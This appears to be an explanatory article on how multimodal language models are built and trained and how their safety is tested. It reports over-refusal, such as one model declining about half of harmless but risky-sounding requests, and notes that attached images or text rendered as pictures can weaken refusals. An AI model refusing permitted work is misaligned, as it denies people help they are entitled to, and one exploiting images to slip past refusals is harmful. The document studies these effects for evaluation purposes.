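# Safety evaluation of multimodal language models trained on text and images

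## How models that read images are built and how their safety is measured

A multimodal language model takes both images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers also call these systems vision-language models (VLMs) or multimodal large language models (MLLMs). OpenAI made such a model widely available in 2023, when it let ChatGPT users attach photographs and diagrams to their questions. Google, Anthropic and many developers of open models have since released models that accept images.

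Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help hurting someone. The methods for teaching and testing refusal were originally developed for typed text. Training a model to read images changes numbers inside the model that also govern its refusals, and an image attached to a request gives the model something else to respond to. Experiments are needed to determine whether either effect makes a model more or less safe, and interpreting them requires some knowledge of how the models work and how the tests are scored.

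### From a photograph to an answer

When a user uploads a photograph of a shop door and types "When does this shop open?", the software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The model works by doing arithmetic on vectors, so the photograph has to be converted into vectors too.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of models whose weights anyone can download, illustrates the conversion with a small picture. The software resizes the picture to 96 by 192 pixels and cuts it into 72 square patches, each 16 pixels on a side. A vision encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns each patch into a vector. It uses information from all the other patches to do this, so it can represent the curve of a "9" on the door as part of the opening hours. Pooling then merges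 the vectors in blocks of three by three, leaving 8. In real use, Gemma 4 allows more vectors per image, between 70 and 1,120 depending on the setting.

A small network, the projection, then converts the encoder's output into the form that the language model expects. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, the projection has two layers and merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). After that, the system treats the image much like text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this step for the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, in which the patch vectors join the vectors for the words in the language model's context. Qwen3-VL also adds some encoder output directly to the language model's first three layers. The language model, called the backbone, computes a probability for every token that might come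 next, picks one, appends it and repeats, until it has written "At nine o'clock."

Training usually scores a model only on the words it predicts. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) point out in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* that a model can therefore get better at predicting the text around images without using the images much, because captions and questions follow predictable patterns. The usual measure of progress is validation loss, the average prediction error on held-out data, given in nats (lower is better). In one of their runs, the loss on scanned documents fell by 0.83 nats over training, but replacing the document with a plain grey image never raised it by more than 0.11, so most of the improvement was in predicting language.

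That run used an encoder-free design, which drops the separate vision encoder. Most Gemma 4 models have an encoder with 150 million or 550 million parameters, but the 12-billion-parameter version has none. It takes patches of 48 by 48 pixels, the same area that one pooled vector covers in the other models. It passes each patch through a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters and adds a marker for the patch's position. The backbone does the remaining visual processing. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models of this design to handle text, audio and images together.

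An encoder can already interpret much of an image before it is added to a language model, because it has typically been trained to match pictures with captions. In small models, Ge and colleagues found that seeing the document raised accuracy on digits in the answers from 62% to 90% with a pretrained encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without one. Large released encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B, got nearly as much from the layout of the same documents as encoder-based models did, so the disadvantage is not permanent.

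### Where images enter training

Training has several stages. In text pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other writing. Multimodal pretraining continues next-token prediction on image-caption pairs and on interleaved documents, such as web pages, where text and images alternate. The data mixture is the relative shares of plain text, captions and interleaved documents. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it. Safety training teaches it which requests to decline.

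Training for instruction following and training for safety often overlap. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats them as one step in its description of an early Qwen-VL model. Safety work can also start much earlier. Google DeepMind filtered Gemma 4's pretraining data to reduce the risk of unsafe output, and later removed unsafe answers from the tuning examples.

Developers introduce images at different points. The table compares Qwen3-VL with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026).

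| Stage | Qwen3-VL | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text pretraining | Starts from the Qwen3 language models | Starts from Kimi K2, with 15 trillion tokens of text |
| Preparing the vision parts | Further encoder training, then 67 billion tokens in which only the projection learns | 1 trillion tokens in which only the encoder learns |
| Joint pretraining on text and images | About 1 trillion tokens; all parts learn | 15 trillion tokens; encoder and backbone learn |
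| Longer documents and videos | About 1 trillion tokens, then 100 billion | 500 billion tokens, then 200 billion |
| Instruction tuning | Examples with long reasoning, then imitation of stronger models | Text-only examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | On text and image tasks together |

The second row matters for safety. While the backbone is frozen, the same typed request produces the same output probabilities. Joint pretraining can change every weight, including those set by any earlier safety training, so the order of the stages matters. A developer who adds vision to a finished chat model trains on images after safety training, which may undo some of that safety training. One who starts from a raw pretrained backbone can do the safety training last, on a model that already reads images.

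Later training on text alone can also affect how a model handles images. Kimi K2.5's instruction tuning used only text, and the Kimi Team found in preliminary experiments that adding images gave much worse results on visual tasks that require the model to use tools. Skills taught in text can therefore carry over to images, but refusals may not carry over as well, partly because image vectors and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions inside a model, which is known as the modality gap.

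### Two meanings of "early fusion"

Papers define "early fusion" differently, which can make compatible results look contradictory. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) defines it by when training on images begins. An early-fusion model trains on images from the first step of pretraining, while a late-fusion model first trains on text alone. Both kinds have a pretrained vision encoder.

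*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes early fusion from late fusion by architecture. Its late-fusion models have a vision encoder and its early-fusion models do not, but both learn from images and text together from the start. All of its late-fusion models would therefore count as early fusion under a definition based on when training on images begins.

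*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses a third definition. It classifies LLaVA, an open model from 2023, as early fusion because the encoder's output joins the text before the backbone's first layer. Under the other two definitions, LLaVA is late fusion because it was built by connecting an already trained encoder to an already trained chat model.

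From here on, "early fusion" and "late fusion" refer only to when images enter training, and "encoder-free" describes the architecture. "Native" is best avoided because its meaning varies. Shukor and colleagues reserve it for models trained from scratch on all kinds of data. The Kimi Team applies it to Kimi K2.5, whose backbone had processed 15 trillion tokens of text before images were introduced. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5 among the early-fusion models that the field has been moving towards. Defined strictly by timing, the released model is late fusion with an unusually long phase of joint training on text and images, although its developers argue for early fusion based on separate comparison runs.

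### What a safety test counts

A safety test needs a set of requests, the model's replies, a judge to label each reply, and a score. For example, *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests each model on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that only sound risky, such as a question about creating a convincing online persona for a prank. A language model acting as the judge labels each reply as a direct refusal, an indirect refusal or an answer. Both kinds of refusal count as refusing.

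The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. On harmful requests, the two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still give nothing dangerous. If it declines 70 of 100 harmful requests, answers 20 harmfully, and gives vague or confused answers to the other 10, its refusal rate is 70% and its attack success rate is 20%. Images can increase the number of harmless answers to harmful requests, because a model that misreads the picture may answer a different question from the one asked.

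A refusal rate on harmful requests alone can badly mislead. Take three invented models, each facing 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 30 |
| C | 90 | 10 |

On a test with only harmful requests, B and C score the same, 20 points above A. Adding harmless requests shows that C has become better at telling the two kinds apart, while B has mostly become readier to refuse both. By the measure that Zhang and colleagues borrow from signal detection theory, A and B distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well and differ only in their threshold for refusing. A model that refused everything would score 100 on the harmful set. A harmful-only test can also mislead when refusals fall. If adding an image takes a model from B's figures to A's, the test records a 20-point loss but does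 not show that the model has also stopped refusing 20 harmless requests.

Over-refusal depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B ordinary, unrelated questions without an image, and it refused 2.0% of them. The 8B Instruct edition refused 50.3% of the harmless but risky-sounding requests that Zhang and colleagues used, also without an image. The judges differed too, but probably not by enough to explain so large a gap. Both figures are valid, but a paper that reports only the refusal rate for ordinary requests does not show the rate for borderline ones, and vice versa.

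### How far to trust the judge

The simplest way to judge whether a model has refused is to search its answer for stock phrases. Li and colleagues first search for 17 phrases such as "I cannot". Because a model can refuse without using any of them, they then have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check the answers that the search labelled as compliant. Their main refusal rates are based on GPT-4o's labels.

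Judge models agree well on some questions and poorly on others. Zhang and colleagues had a second judge relabel 85,927 answers, and the two judges agreed on whether the model had refused or answered in 95.3% of cases. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, human reviewers agreed with more than 87% of a judge model's labels. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven automatic judges labelled the same answers as harmful or safe, and their agreement was only 0.232 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Percentages and kappa are not directly comparable, but the difference probably also reflects the question, because a refusal is usually easy to recognise, while judging harm requires deciding how much detail is too much.

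Much of the difficulty in judging whether answers are safe comes from partial answers. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers, deliberately sampled to favour cases where automatic judges had disagreed. After the two resolved their differences, they labelled only 132 answers as clearly safe or clearly harmful, and GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that a judge checked against one model's answers is less reliable on another's.

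Attack success rates from papers that use different judges are a weak basis for ranking models. A change in the rate within one paper, measured by one judge, is more reliable because a judge that is too lenient will tend to be lenient on both sides of the comparison. But if attaching an image changes the style of a model's answers, for example by making them shorter or more descriptive, the judge's errors may change too.

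### Three comparisons that answer different questions

"Does vision make a model less safe?" can mean at least three things, and papers often slide from one to another.

One way to measure how multimodal training affects safety is to compare a multimodal model with its own text-only backbone. The tester gives both the same typed requests, with no image, and any difference comes from the training in between. That training rarely consists of images alone. The Qwen Team reports that its largest Qwen3-VL model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks, but Qwen3-VL also went through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to images. The same would be true of any change in its refusals. For some models the comparison is impossible. Gemma 4 12B, for example, was trained from scratch with images in its data, so it has no text-only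 original.

A second option is to test one model with and without an image. The weights are identical, so only the input can explain a difference. Li and colleagues crossed three kinds of typed query with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and three styles of rendered text (words shown as a picture). Adding a picture to a typed request is a different experiment from moving the request into the picture, because the second also tests whether the model can read it. A model may refuse typed requests exactly as its backbone did, and so pass the first comparison, but fail this one by refusing less reliably when a photograph is attached.

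Finally, one can compare two models with different training. Li and colleagues' ten models include six that began as text-only systems and four whose developers released them as natively multimodal. These also differ in size, data and safety training, so a gap in refusal between the groups would be weak evidence about the effect of introducing images earlier or later. Controlled pretraining avoids this problem. For *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without an encoder at 11 sizes, using the same data and optimization set-up. Liew and colleagues similarly varied the timing and the data mixture. But these experiments measure how well a model predicts text, mostly before it has been trained to refuse anything, so the evidence on refusal comes largely from released models that differ in many other ways.

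## When to add images during training: experiments on timing and architecture

When the amount of text and captioned images is fixed, late fusion leaves fewer training steps for the images than early fusion, so images make up a larger share of the data in each of those steps. Liew and colleagues designed their timing experiment around that constraint. Whether to use a pretrained vision encoder is a separate decision, and most of the evidence on it comes from models trained on images from the start.

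### One data budget, six schedules

The models in the timing study combine a language model based on the design of Google's open Gemma 3 family with SigLIP 2, a pretrained vision encoder. Liew and colleagues trained five sizes, from 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters including the encoder. The plain text came from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages. The image-caption pairs came from ReLAION, a public collection of web images, and the team rewrote the captions to improve them. After adding images, the team continued to train every part of the model.

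The timing runs used models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters and a budget of about 56 billion tokens, or 56,000 steps of roughly a million tokens each. Every schedule contained about 25,000 steps' worth of image-caption data and 31,000 of text, and only the order differed.

| Text-only steps at the start | Image-caption share afterwards | Caption loss, 300M | Text loss, 300M | Caption loss, 1B | Text loss, 1B |
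|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.149 | 3.410 | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 4,000 | 0.48 | 1.142 | 3.419 | 0.960 | 3.036 |
| 8,000 | 0.52 | 1.128 | 3.429 | not run | not run |
| 16,000 | 0.63 | 1.098 | 3.457 | 0.930 | 3.079 |
| 24,000 | 0.78 | 1.049 | 3.534 | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.990 | 6.314 | 0.871 | 5.854 |

At both sizes, each delay lowered the loss on captions and raised the loss on text. The last schedule ran about 1,000 text steps over budget because the team reused an existing checkpoint, but the extra steps are too few to affect the pattern.

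### How the loss formula works

Liew and colleagues describe these losses with a formula that has three parts:

loss = floor + base term ± shift

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The base term is A × D^(−α), where A and α are fitted constants and D is the amount of useful data seen so far, so the term shrinks as training goes on.

Tokens of different kinds count differently towards D. For text loss, one image-caption token is worth 0.438 text tokens. For caption loss, one text token is worth only 0.013 image-caption tokens. This is consistent with the raw curves, where models first trained on very different amounts of text followed nearly the same caption-loss curve once captions were added. Interleaved documents behave more like ordinary text than captions do, and each of their tokens is worth 0.765 text tokens for text loss.

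These exchange rates cannot explain the timing results, because all the schedules have practically the same totals of text and captions, and so the same D. What differs is the shift. Captions pull the weights towards predicting short descriptions, and plain text pulls them back. The formula expresses the outcome of this competition as a fraction:

pull = kR / (kR + 1 − R)

Here R is the image-caption share, and k is the strength of one image-caption token relative to one text token. The shift is the product of this fraction, a maximum size B, and a build-up factor that rises from 0 towards 1 as training with images continues. For text loss the shift is a penalty, with k = 0.105 and B = 0.741 nats at the 300M size. Because k is small, the penalty stays modest until captions dominate the mixture, then rises steeply. For caption loss the shift is a benefit, and because k is 1.95, moderate caption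 shares are enough to get much of it.

The fraction comes from the chemistry of reversible reactions. Liew and colleagues picture the model's capacity as sites on a surface that flip between a text state and an image state, depending on which kind of token hits them. They call this a toy model, and the evidence for the formula is how well it fits the data. On runs they left out of the fitting, its typical error was 0.0036 nats for text and 0.0084 nats for captions.

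### The text penalty at two image shares

The penalty more than triples between the schedules with shares of 0.45 and 0.78, although the share less than doubles. At 0.45, kR is 0.105 × 0.45 = 0.047. Dividing that by 0.047 + 0.55 gives a pull of 0.079, and multiplying the pull by 0.741 gives a penalty of 0.059 nats. At 0.78, kR is 0.082, the pull is 0.082 / (0.082 + 0.22) = 0.271, and the penalty is 0.201 nats.

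The predicted gap between the two schedules is therefore 0.142 nats. The measured text losses at 300M were 3.4095 and 3.5341, a gap of 0.125.

Part of the mismatch comes from treating the shift as complete. With the fitted constants, the build-up factor reaches about 0.96 in the run that had images for all 56,000 steps and about 0.93 in the run that had them for 32,000. Including this factor reduces the predicted gap to about 0.13. The remaining mismatch is unsurprising for a fitted curve, because the constants have some error, a share of 0.78 is close to the highest value in the text fit (0.82), and each schedule has only one measured loss at this size. With the floor and the base term added, the formula gives losses of 3.41 and 3.54, both within about 0.01 nats of the measurements.

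The formula also implies that no intermediate schedule minimizes either loss. With the totals fixed, the shift depends only on kC + T, where C is the total caption data and T is the text remaining when images are introduced. Liew and colleagues prove that the shift always grows as a longer text-only stage reduces T. Text loss is lowest with images from the first step, and caption loss is lowest with all the captions at the end, so a developer who cares about both has to trade one off against the other.

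### When the later stage contains no text

In the last row of the table, the second stage consists of captions alone, so the pull is 1 and the formula gives a text penalty of at most 0.741 nats. The text loss of the 300M model was in fact 2.9 nats higher than with early fusion (6.31 versus 3.41). At a loss of 3.41, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, and at 6.31, among about 550. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending for a short passage from four options, fell from 36.9% to 29.4%, and guessing would score 25%.

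When the training data contains no plain text, nothing offsets the influence of the captions. Liew and colleagues excluded this case from their text fit and treat it as the boundary where the formula stops working.

The collapse distorts any comparison between the first and last rows, because the late-fusion model in the last row can barely handle text. Developers normally keep text in the later stage, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2.5, so comparing the first row with the 0.78 row is fairer. At 300M, the delay raised text loss by 0.125 nats and lowered caption loss by 0.100. At 1B, it raised text loss by 0.133 and lowered caption loss by 0.063. Early fusion still does better on text, but the margin is about twenty times smaller than in the comparison with the last row.

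Even that margin may overstate the difference in a finished model. The timing runs kept the learning rate (the size of each weight update) constant, but developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Liew and colleagues found that lowering it recovers a substantial part of the text performance lost in caption-heavy runs. This narrows the gap between early and late fusion but does not reverse it.

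### What changes with model size

Adding images latest in training gave lower caption loss than adding them earliest, but this advantage shrank from 0.159 nats at 300M parameters to 0.095 at 1B. The accompanying increase in text loss hardly changed. In fits across the five model sizes, the difference in caption loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of model size, while the difference in text loss does not depend on size.

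Liew and colleagues also estimate that an early-fusion model would need about 39 billion extra caption tokens at 300M parameters, and about 23 billion at 1B, to match the caption loss of late fusion. The whole budget contained only about 25 billion caption tokens, so late fusion's advantage is large at both sizes, though smaller at 1B.

The trend favours early fusion for bigger models, but its exact rate is uncertain. A strict square-root rule would have cut the advantage to about 0.078 nats at 1 billion parameters, so the advantage in the timing runs shrank somewhat more slowly than the fit implies. The largest model in the fit has 3.5 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion.

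### Caption loss and visual questions

If late fusion lowers caption loss, late-fusion models should also be better at answering questions about images. Testing this on models that have only been pretrained is awkward, because they have not learned to follow instructions. They may tend to answer "yes" to every yes-or-no question, whatever the image shows.

Liew and colleagues therefore rewrote the questions as statements. For MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about pictures, they turned each pair of questions into two statements that differ in one detail, and checked whether the model assigned the true one a higher probability. They did something similar with GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. For DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, they measured how well the model predicted the correct answer. Removing the image lowered MME accuracy by 9 to 13 points, so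 the models were using the images.

Benchmark scores did not follow caption loss, and the rank correlation between caption loss and each of the three benchmarks changed sign between the two model sizes. At 300M, MME accuracy was 67.0% with the earliest schedule and 67.7% with the latest. At 1B, it was 70.6% with the earliest and 68.4% with the latest. On GQA, the early model scored higher at 300M and the late model scored higher at 1B.

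Liew and colleagues suggest this may be because answering a question about an image takes language ability as well as vision, so a gain in one can cancel a loss in the other. Caption loss also partly reflects predictable phrasing. But five or six schedules per size, with scores a point or two apart, would be too few to reveal a modest benefit. The team concludes that early fusion is the better recipe. Their data firmly support that for text, but for vision they show only that late fusion brought no visible gain on these tests.

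### Timing in other developers' runs

The Kimi Team compared three points in training at which to start adding images, keeping the total amounts of text and image data fixed. Even the schedule that added images latest kept half the tokens as text, which avoids the collapse.

| Images start after | Image share from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
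|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

In the Kimi comparison, the model that started training on images earliest scored best on five of the six measures and was a tenth of a point behind the best on the sixth. Its lead over the model that started latest was under a point on text reasoning and code, but more than four points on visual reasoning and on reading text in images. Those visual gains are larger than any in the smaller models of Liew and colleagues. They do not contradict the caption-loss result, because the Kimi comparison uses task scores, and caption loss did not predict those in the smaller models either.

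*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, by a team led from Meta, reports a larger test. Its models have 13.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are active for any one token, and they trained on 2 trillion tokens. One model received images from the start and another only after 60% of training, but both received the same total number of image tokens. The early model scored higher on language tasks (52.9 against 51.8) and visual understanding (41.4 against 40.7), while the late model scored higher on charts and text in images (26.2 against 25.2). Half of the image data was used to teach the models to generate images. All runs used the same random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the scores vary by chance, and differences of about a point are weak evidence.

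The Meta team also ran a wider sweep in which it delayed images by up to 800 billion tokens out of a trillion. Most visual scores fell steadily as the delay grew. But starting later also reduced the number of image tokens, from 500 billion to 100 billion, so the sweep cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of having less image data.

A further experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* suggests how a long text-only stage might harm vision. The team started with checkpoints trained on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text and gave each the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training. In models with more text-only training, text tokens attended less to the image, and the layers reserved for images were less active. The team calls this "vision laziness", because a model that already predicts text well can lower its loss without relying much on the image. Weak activity is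 indirect evidence, since a model could in principle use a weak signal well, but it is consistent with the lower visual scores.

All of these comparisons count the text-only stage as part of the training budget. For a developer who already has a good text model, late fusion can require much less additional training. Shukor and colleagues compared a model trained from scratch with one that started from a 1-billion-parameter text model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions in under 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on text and interleaved documents. This matches the exchange rates of Liew and colleagues, in which earlier text training helps greatly with later text and very little with captions.

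The timing study did not measure safety, and nobody can convert a rise of 0.12 nats in text loss into a change in refusal rate. But the collapse suggests testing whether, when models that have already learned to refuse are later trained on captions, keeping text in the mixture limits any damage to their refusals.

### Models with and without a vision encoder

The choice of architecture raises a similar question about how much a head start helps, in this case the visual knowledge in a pretrained encoder. In their main experiments, part of a study of 457 models, Shukor and colleagues compared the two designs without that head start by initializing all weights randomly, including the encoder's. The models had about 0.3 to 4 billion parameters, and the standard data mixture was 45% captions, 45% interleaved documents and 10% text.

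Models with and without an image encoder performed almost identically. In both designs, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.049. The encoder-free models were slightly ahead at small sizes, but the difference faded as models grew. The encoder-free models also trained faster and used less memory. After instruction tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter encoder-free model averaged 47.6% on visual questions, compared with 46.8% for its encoder-based counterpart. An encoder therefore seems to give no advantage when it is trained from scratch.

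Most developers, however, attach a pretrained image encoder. Shukor and colleagues tested this too. They started an encoder-free model and a model with CLIP, a widely used pretrained encoder, from the same pretrained text model. With longer training, the encoder-free model matched the model with CLIP on text and interleaved documents, but the gap on captions was harder to close.

In their main case, Chen and colleagues used a pretrained encoder, a version of SigLIP 2 with about 400 million parameters. The language models had 1.1 to 44 billion parameters, of which at most 2.4 billion were active per token. Models with and without the encoder received the same images, cut into the same number of visual tokens. On text, the encoder-free models needed about 2% more computation than models with the encoder to reach the same loss. On multimodal data, they needed about 1.6 times as much at the largest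 budget in the fit, 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOPs, a count of the arithmetic done in training).

The two studies are compatible once we account for how much training the encoder had at the start. They also differ on how to allocate extra computation. Shukor and colleagues found that encoder-based designs should put more of it into a bigger model, while Chen and colleagues found that encoder-free designs should do so on multimodal data. The encoder's prior training probably explains this difference too, because a backbone that receives patches already processed by a pretrained encoder has less visual work to do and so needs to grow less.

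### Will encoder-free models catch up?

The disadvantage shrank as Chen and colleagues increased the training compute. Extrapolating from their curves, they predict that the two designs will perform equally well at about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10^21 to 10^22. The estimate is about twice as high for models trained on five times the usual amount of data for their size, as developers often do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Both estimates are far below the roughly 10^25 FLOPs used to pretrain Kimi K2.5.

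The crossing point is an extrapolation to six times the largest budget in the fit. When the team tested its method on held-out results, it extrapolated multimodal loss by a factor of only 2.5, with errors of up to about 2%. The two curves converge slowly, so a small error in either could move the crossing a long way. The prediction also assumes that both designs have the same loss floor and that the encoder stays at 400 million parameters while the rest of the model grows. With a larger encoder, the design that uses it might keep its lead for longer. But counting the compute needed to run the encoder during training, which the calculation leaves out, would move the crossing to a smaller budget.

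After about 100 billion training tokens, the encoder-based model still had a wide lead on visual benchmarks, though the lead shrank with model size. Its average score across eleven tests was 11.4 points higher at 8 billion total parameters and 6.5 points higher (57.7 versus 51.2) at 33 billion. At the larger size, it led by 12 points on questions about scanned documents but by only 3 on school science questions with pictures.

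The losses by topic follow the same order. Encoder-free models already nearly matched encoder-based ones on science and mathematics material, where most of the visual content is a few symbols or a simple diagram. They were furthest behind on captions, screenshots of software and text inside images. Chen and colleagues expect them to catch up last in these areas, because these depend on fine visual detail that a pretrained encoder already represents.

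The team also tracked how an encoder-free model learns to process images. Its multimodal loss falls slowly at first and then drops sharply. The training loss covers only text tokens, so the model's representations of image patches improve only when text tokens attend to them, and at first they contain little useful information. Once they become slightly useful, text tokens attend to them more and they improve faster. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, the attention on image tokens rose from 0.22 before the drop to 0.65 after it. From then on, the early layers of the language model do much of the image processing that an encoder would otherwise do.

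These differences matter for any safety test that puts words into a picture, because misreading a harmful request can lower a model's attack success rate. Evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that small encoder-free models are especially likely to misread.

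## How much image data to mix in: pretraining runs compared with text-only training

The timing experiments fixed the amounts of text and image data and varied only their order. Developers also have to choose the amounts, and a common worry is that image data will weaken a model's language ability. Whether it does depends partly on the text-only model used for comparison.

Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of text. Adding 300 billion multimodal tokens makes training about 30% longer, and the natural comparison is a text-only model trained on the same trillion text tokens. A gap between the two suggests that the images interfered with learning from the text or helped it. If the computing budget is fixed, the multimodal tokens must replace 300 billion text tokens, and the fair comparison is a text-only model that used the whole budget to train on text. Images will usually look worse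 in this comparison because the multimodal model has also trained on less text.

### Doubling the data without changing the text

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University added visual data without reducing the amount of text. They trained models from scratch, each with 2.3 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are active for any one token. The text-only model was trained on 520 billion tokens of web text. Three multimodal models were trained on 520 billion tokens of text plus about 520 billion multimodal tokens, from which they also learned to generate images. The first used raw video with no accompanying text, the second used images and captions from the web-collected dataset MetaCLIP, and the third used video, MetaCLIP and videos labelled with actions.

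The team measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. On held-out web text, the model trained with video did slightly better than the text-only model, the full mixture did slightly worse, and the model trained with MetaCLIP did worst. On a private collection of notes, which resembles the training text less, all three multimodal models did worse relative to the text-only model than they had on web text, but they ranked in the same order.

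Raw video contains no words, so the model trained on it still learned to write only from web pages. MetaCLIP adds captions as well as images, and Tong and colleagues suspected that the captions raised perplexity. They measured the cosine distance between three sets of captions and ordinary web text, where 0 means no difference. The distance was 0.196 for the original MetaCLIP captions, 0.215 for captions from the photo library Shutterstock, and 0.286 for a machine-rewritten version of the MetaCLIP captions. The two more distant sets also raised perplexity more, especially on the notes. This is only a correlation across three data points, but the explanation is plausible given what captions look like.

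In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) packed about 12.8 images and their captions into each training sequence of 4,096 tokens. At 256 tokens per image, that leaves about 64 tokens for each caption. Another model wrote the captions to a specification of one or two dense sentences that name the main subject first and never open with "A", "An" or "The". A model trained on this style will probably predict ordinary web pages a little less well. Interleaved documents keep a web page's own paragraphs around its pictures, so the model still trains on longer passages. This fits the exchange rates of Liew and colleagues, in which interleaved tokens lowered text loss more than caption tokens did.

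Developers can't simply avoid captions, because Tong and colleagues' models needed image-text pairs to do well on visual questions. The rewritten captions differed most from ordinary text, but they also improved accuracy on those questions.

### Images without captions can also have a cost

Captions are probably not the whole explanation. In one experiment in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a Meta-led team trained models on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion visual tokens, mostly without captions. Adding plain coloured backgrounds lowered text perplexity by 0.211 compared with training on text alone, while video raised it by 0.052 and stock photographs by 0.075. The team argues that complex images compete with text for the model's limited capacity, while very simple ones use little enough of it that the model can still benefit somewhat.

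The video result conflicts with the one in *Beyond Language Modeling*. The two experiments used different videos, and one used about ten times as much text as the other. Both effects are very small, and a difference of 0.052 from a single random seed could be due to chance.

Sharing weights between text and images had a larger effect. Adding plain backgrounds made perplexity 0.272 worse than with text alone when text and image tokens passed through the same weights, but improved it by 0.211 when each kind of token had its own feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process tokens one at a time). The models in *Beyond Language Modeling* also have separate feed-forward layers by default, so their small text penalties may not carry over to a backbone that shares all its weights between text and images.

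### From 0 to 75 billion multimodal tokens

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent tested whether such effects show up on ordinary benchmarks. They trained every model on 250 billion text tokens and added 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens, a mix of captioned images and documents that interleave text and images. The models have no vision encoder and range from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Unlike the Meta models, they don't learn to generate images, because the training loss covers only text tokens.

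At every model size, models trained with and without images had about the same average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks. The table gives the largest model's final scores, in percent. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and BBH tests reasoning with varied puzzles. SpatialEval tests spatial reasoning, here using only its text questions.

| Multimodal tokens added | Average of 16 | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | BBH | SpatialEval |
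|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.77 | 24.88 | 48.75 | 44.97 | 35.95 |
| 25 billion | 45.50 | 25.29 | 50.49 | 43.60 | 39.28 |
| 50 billion | 45.21 | 23.93 | 53.90 | 45.44 | 38.04 |
| 75 billion | 46.03 | 27.68 | 52.39 | 40.84 | 41.43 |

With 75 billion multimodal tokens, the model scored higher than the text-only model on 11 benchmarks, lower on 4 and the same on 1. But individual scores are noisy. Over its last 25 billion tokens of training, the text-only model's SpatialEval score fell from 40.28 to 35.95, while its BBH score rose from 39.76 to 44.97. Averaging each model's last three checkpoints removes the apparent loss on BBH (42.7 without images, 42.8 with them) but not the gain on SpatialEval (38.1 without images, 42.2 with them).

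The spatial gain comes from two kinds of task, finding a way through a maze and working out positions on a map, both described in text without pictures. The smallest models gained almost nothing, and the advantage grew with model size. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned about spatial relations from images and could apply this knowledge to text.

Extra text in the multimodal data could also explain this result. The data includes captions and web pages, and some of that text presumably describes where things are. The text budgets match only if this extra text is excluded. Training another model on the same captions and web pages with the images removed would distinguish between the two explanations.

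### The same images as a gain or a loss

Wu and colleagues also fitted curves that relate text loss to computation, which allow both comparisons for the same data. According to the fit, a model trained with 0.3 multimodal tokens for every text token needs 0.899 times as much computation on text as a text-only model to reach the same loss.

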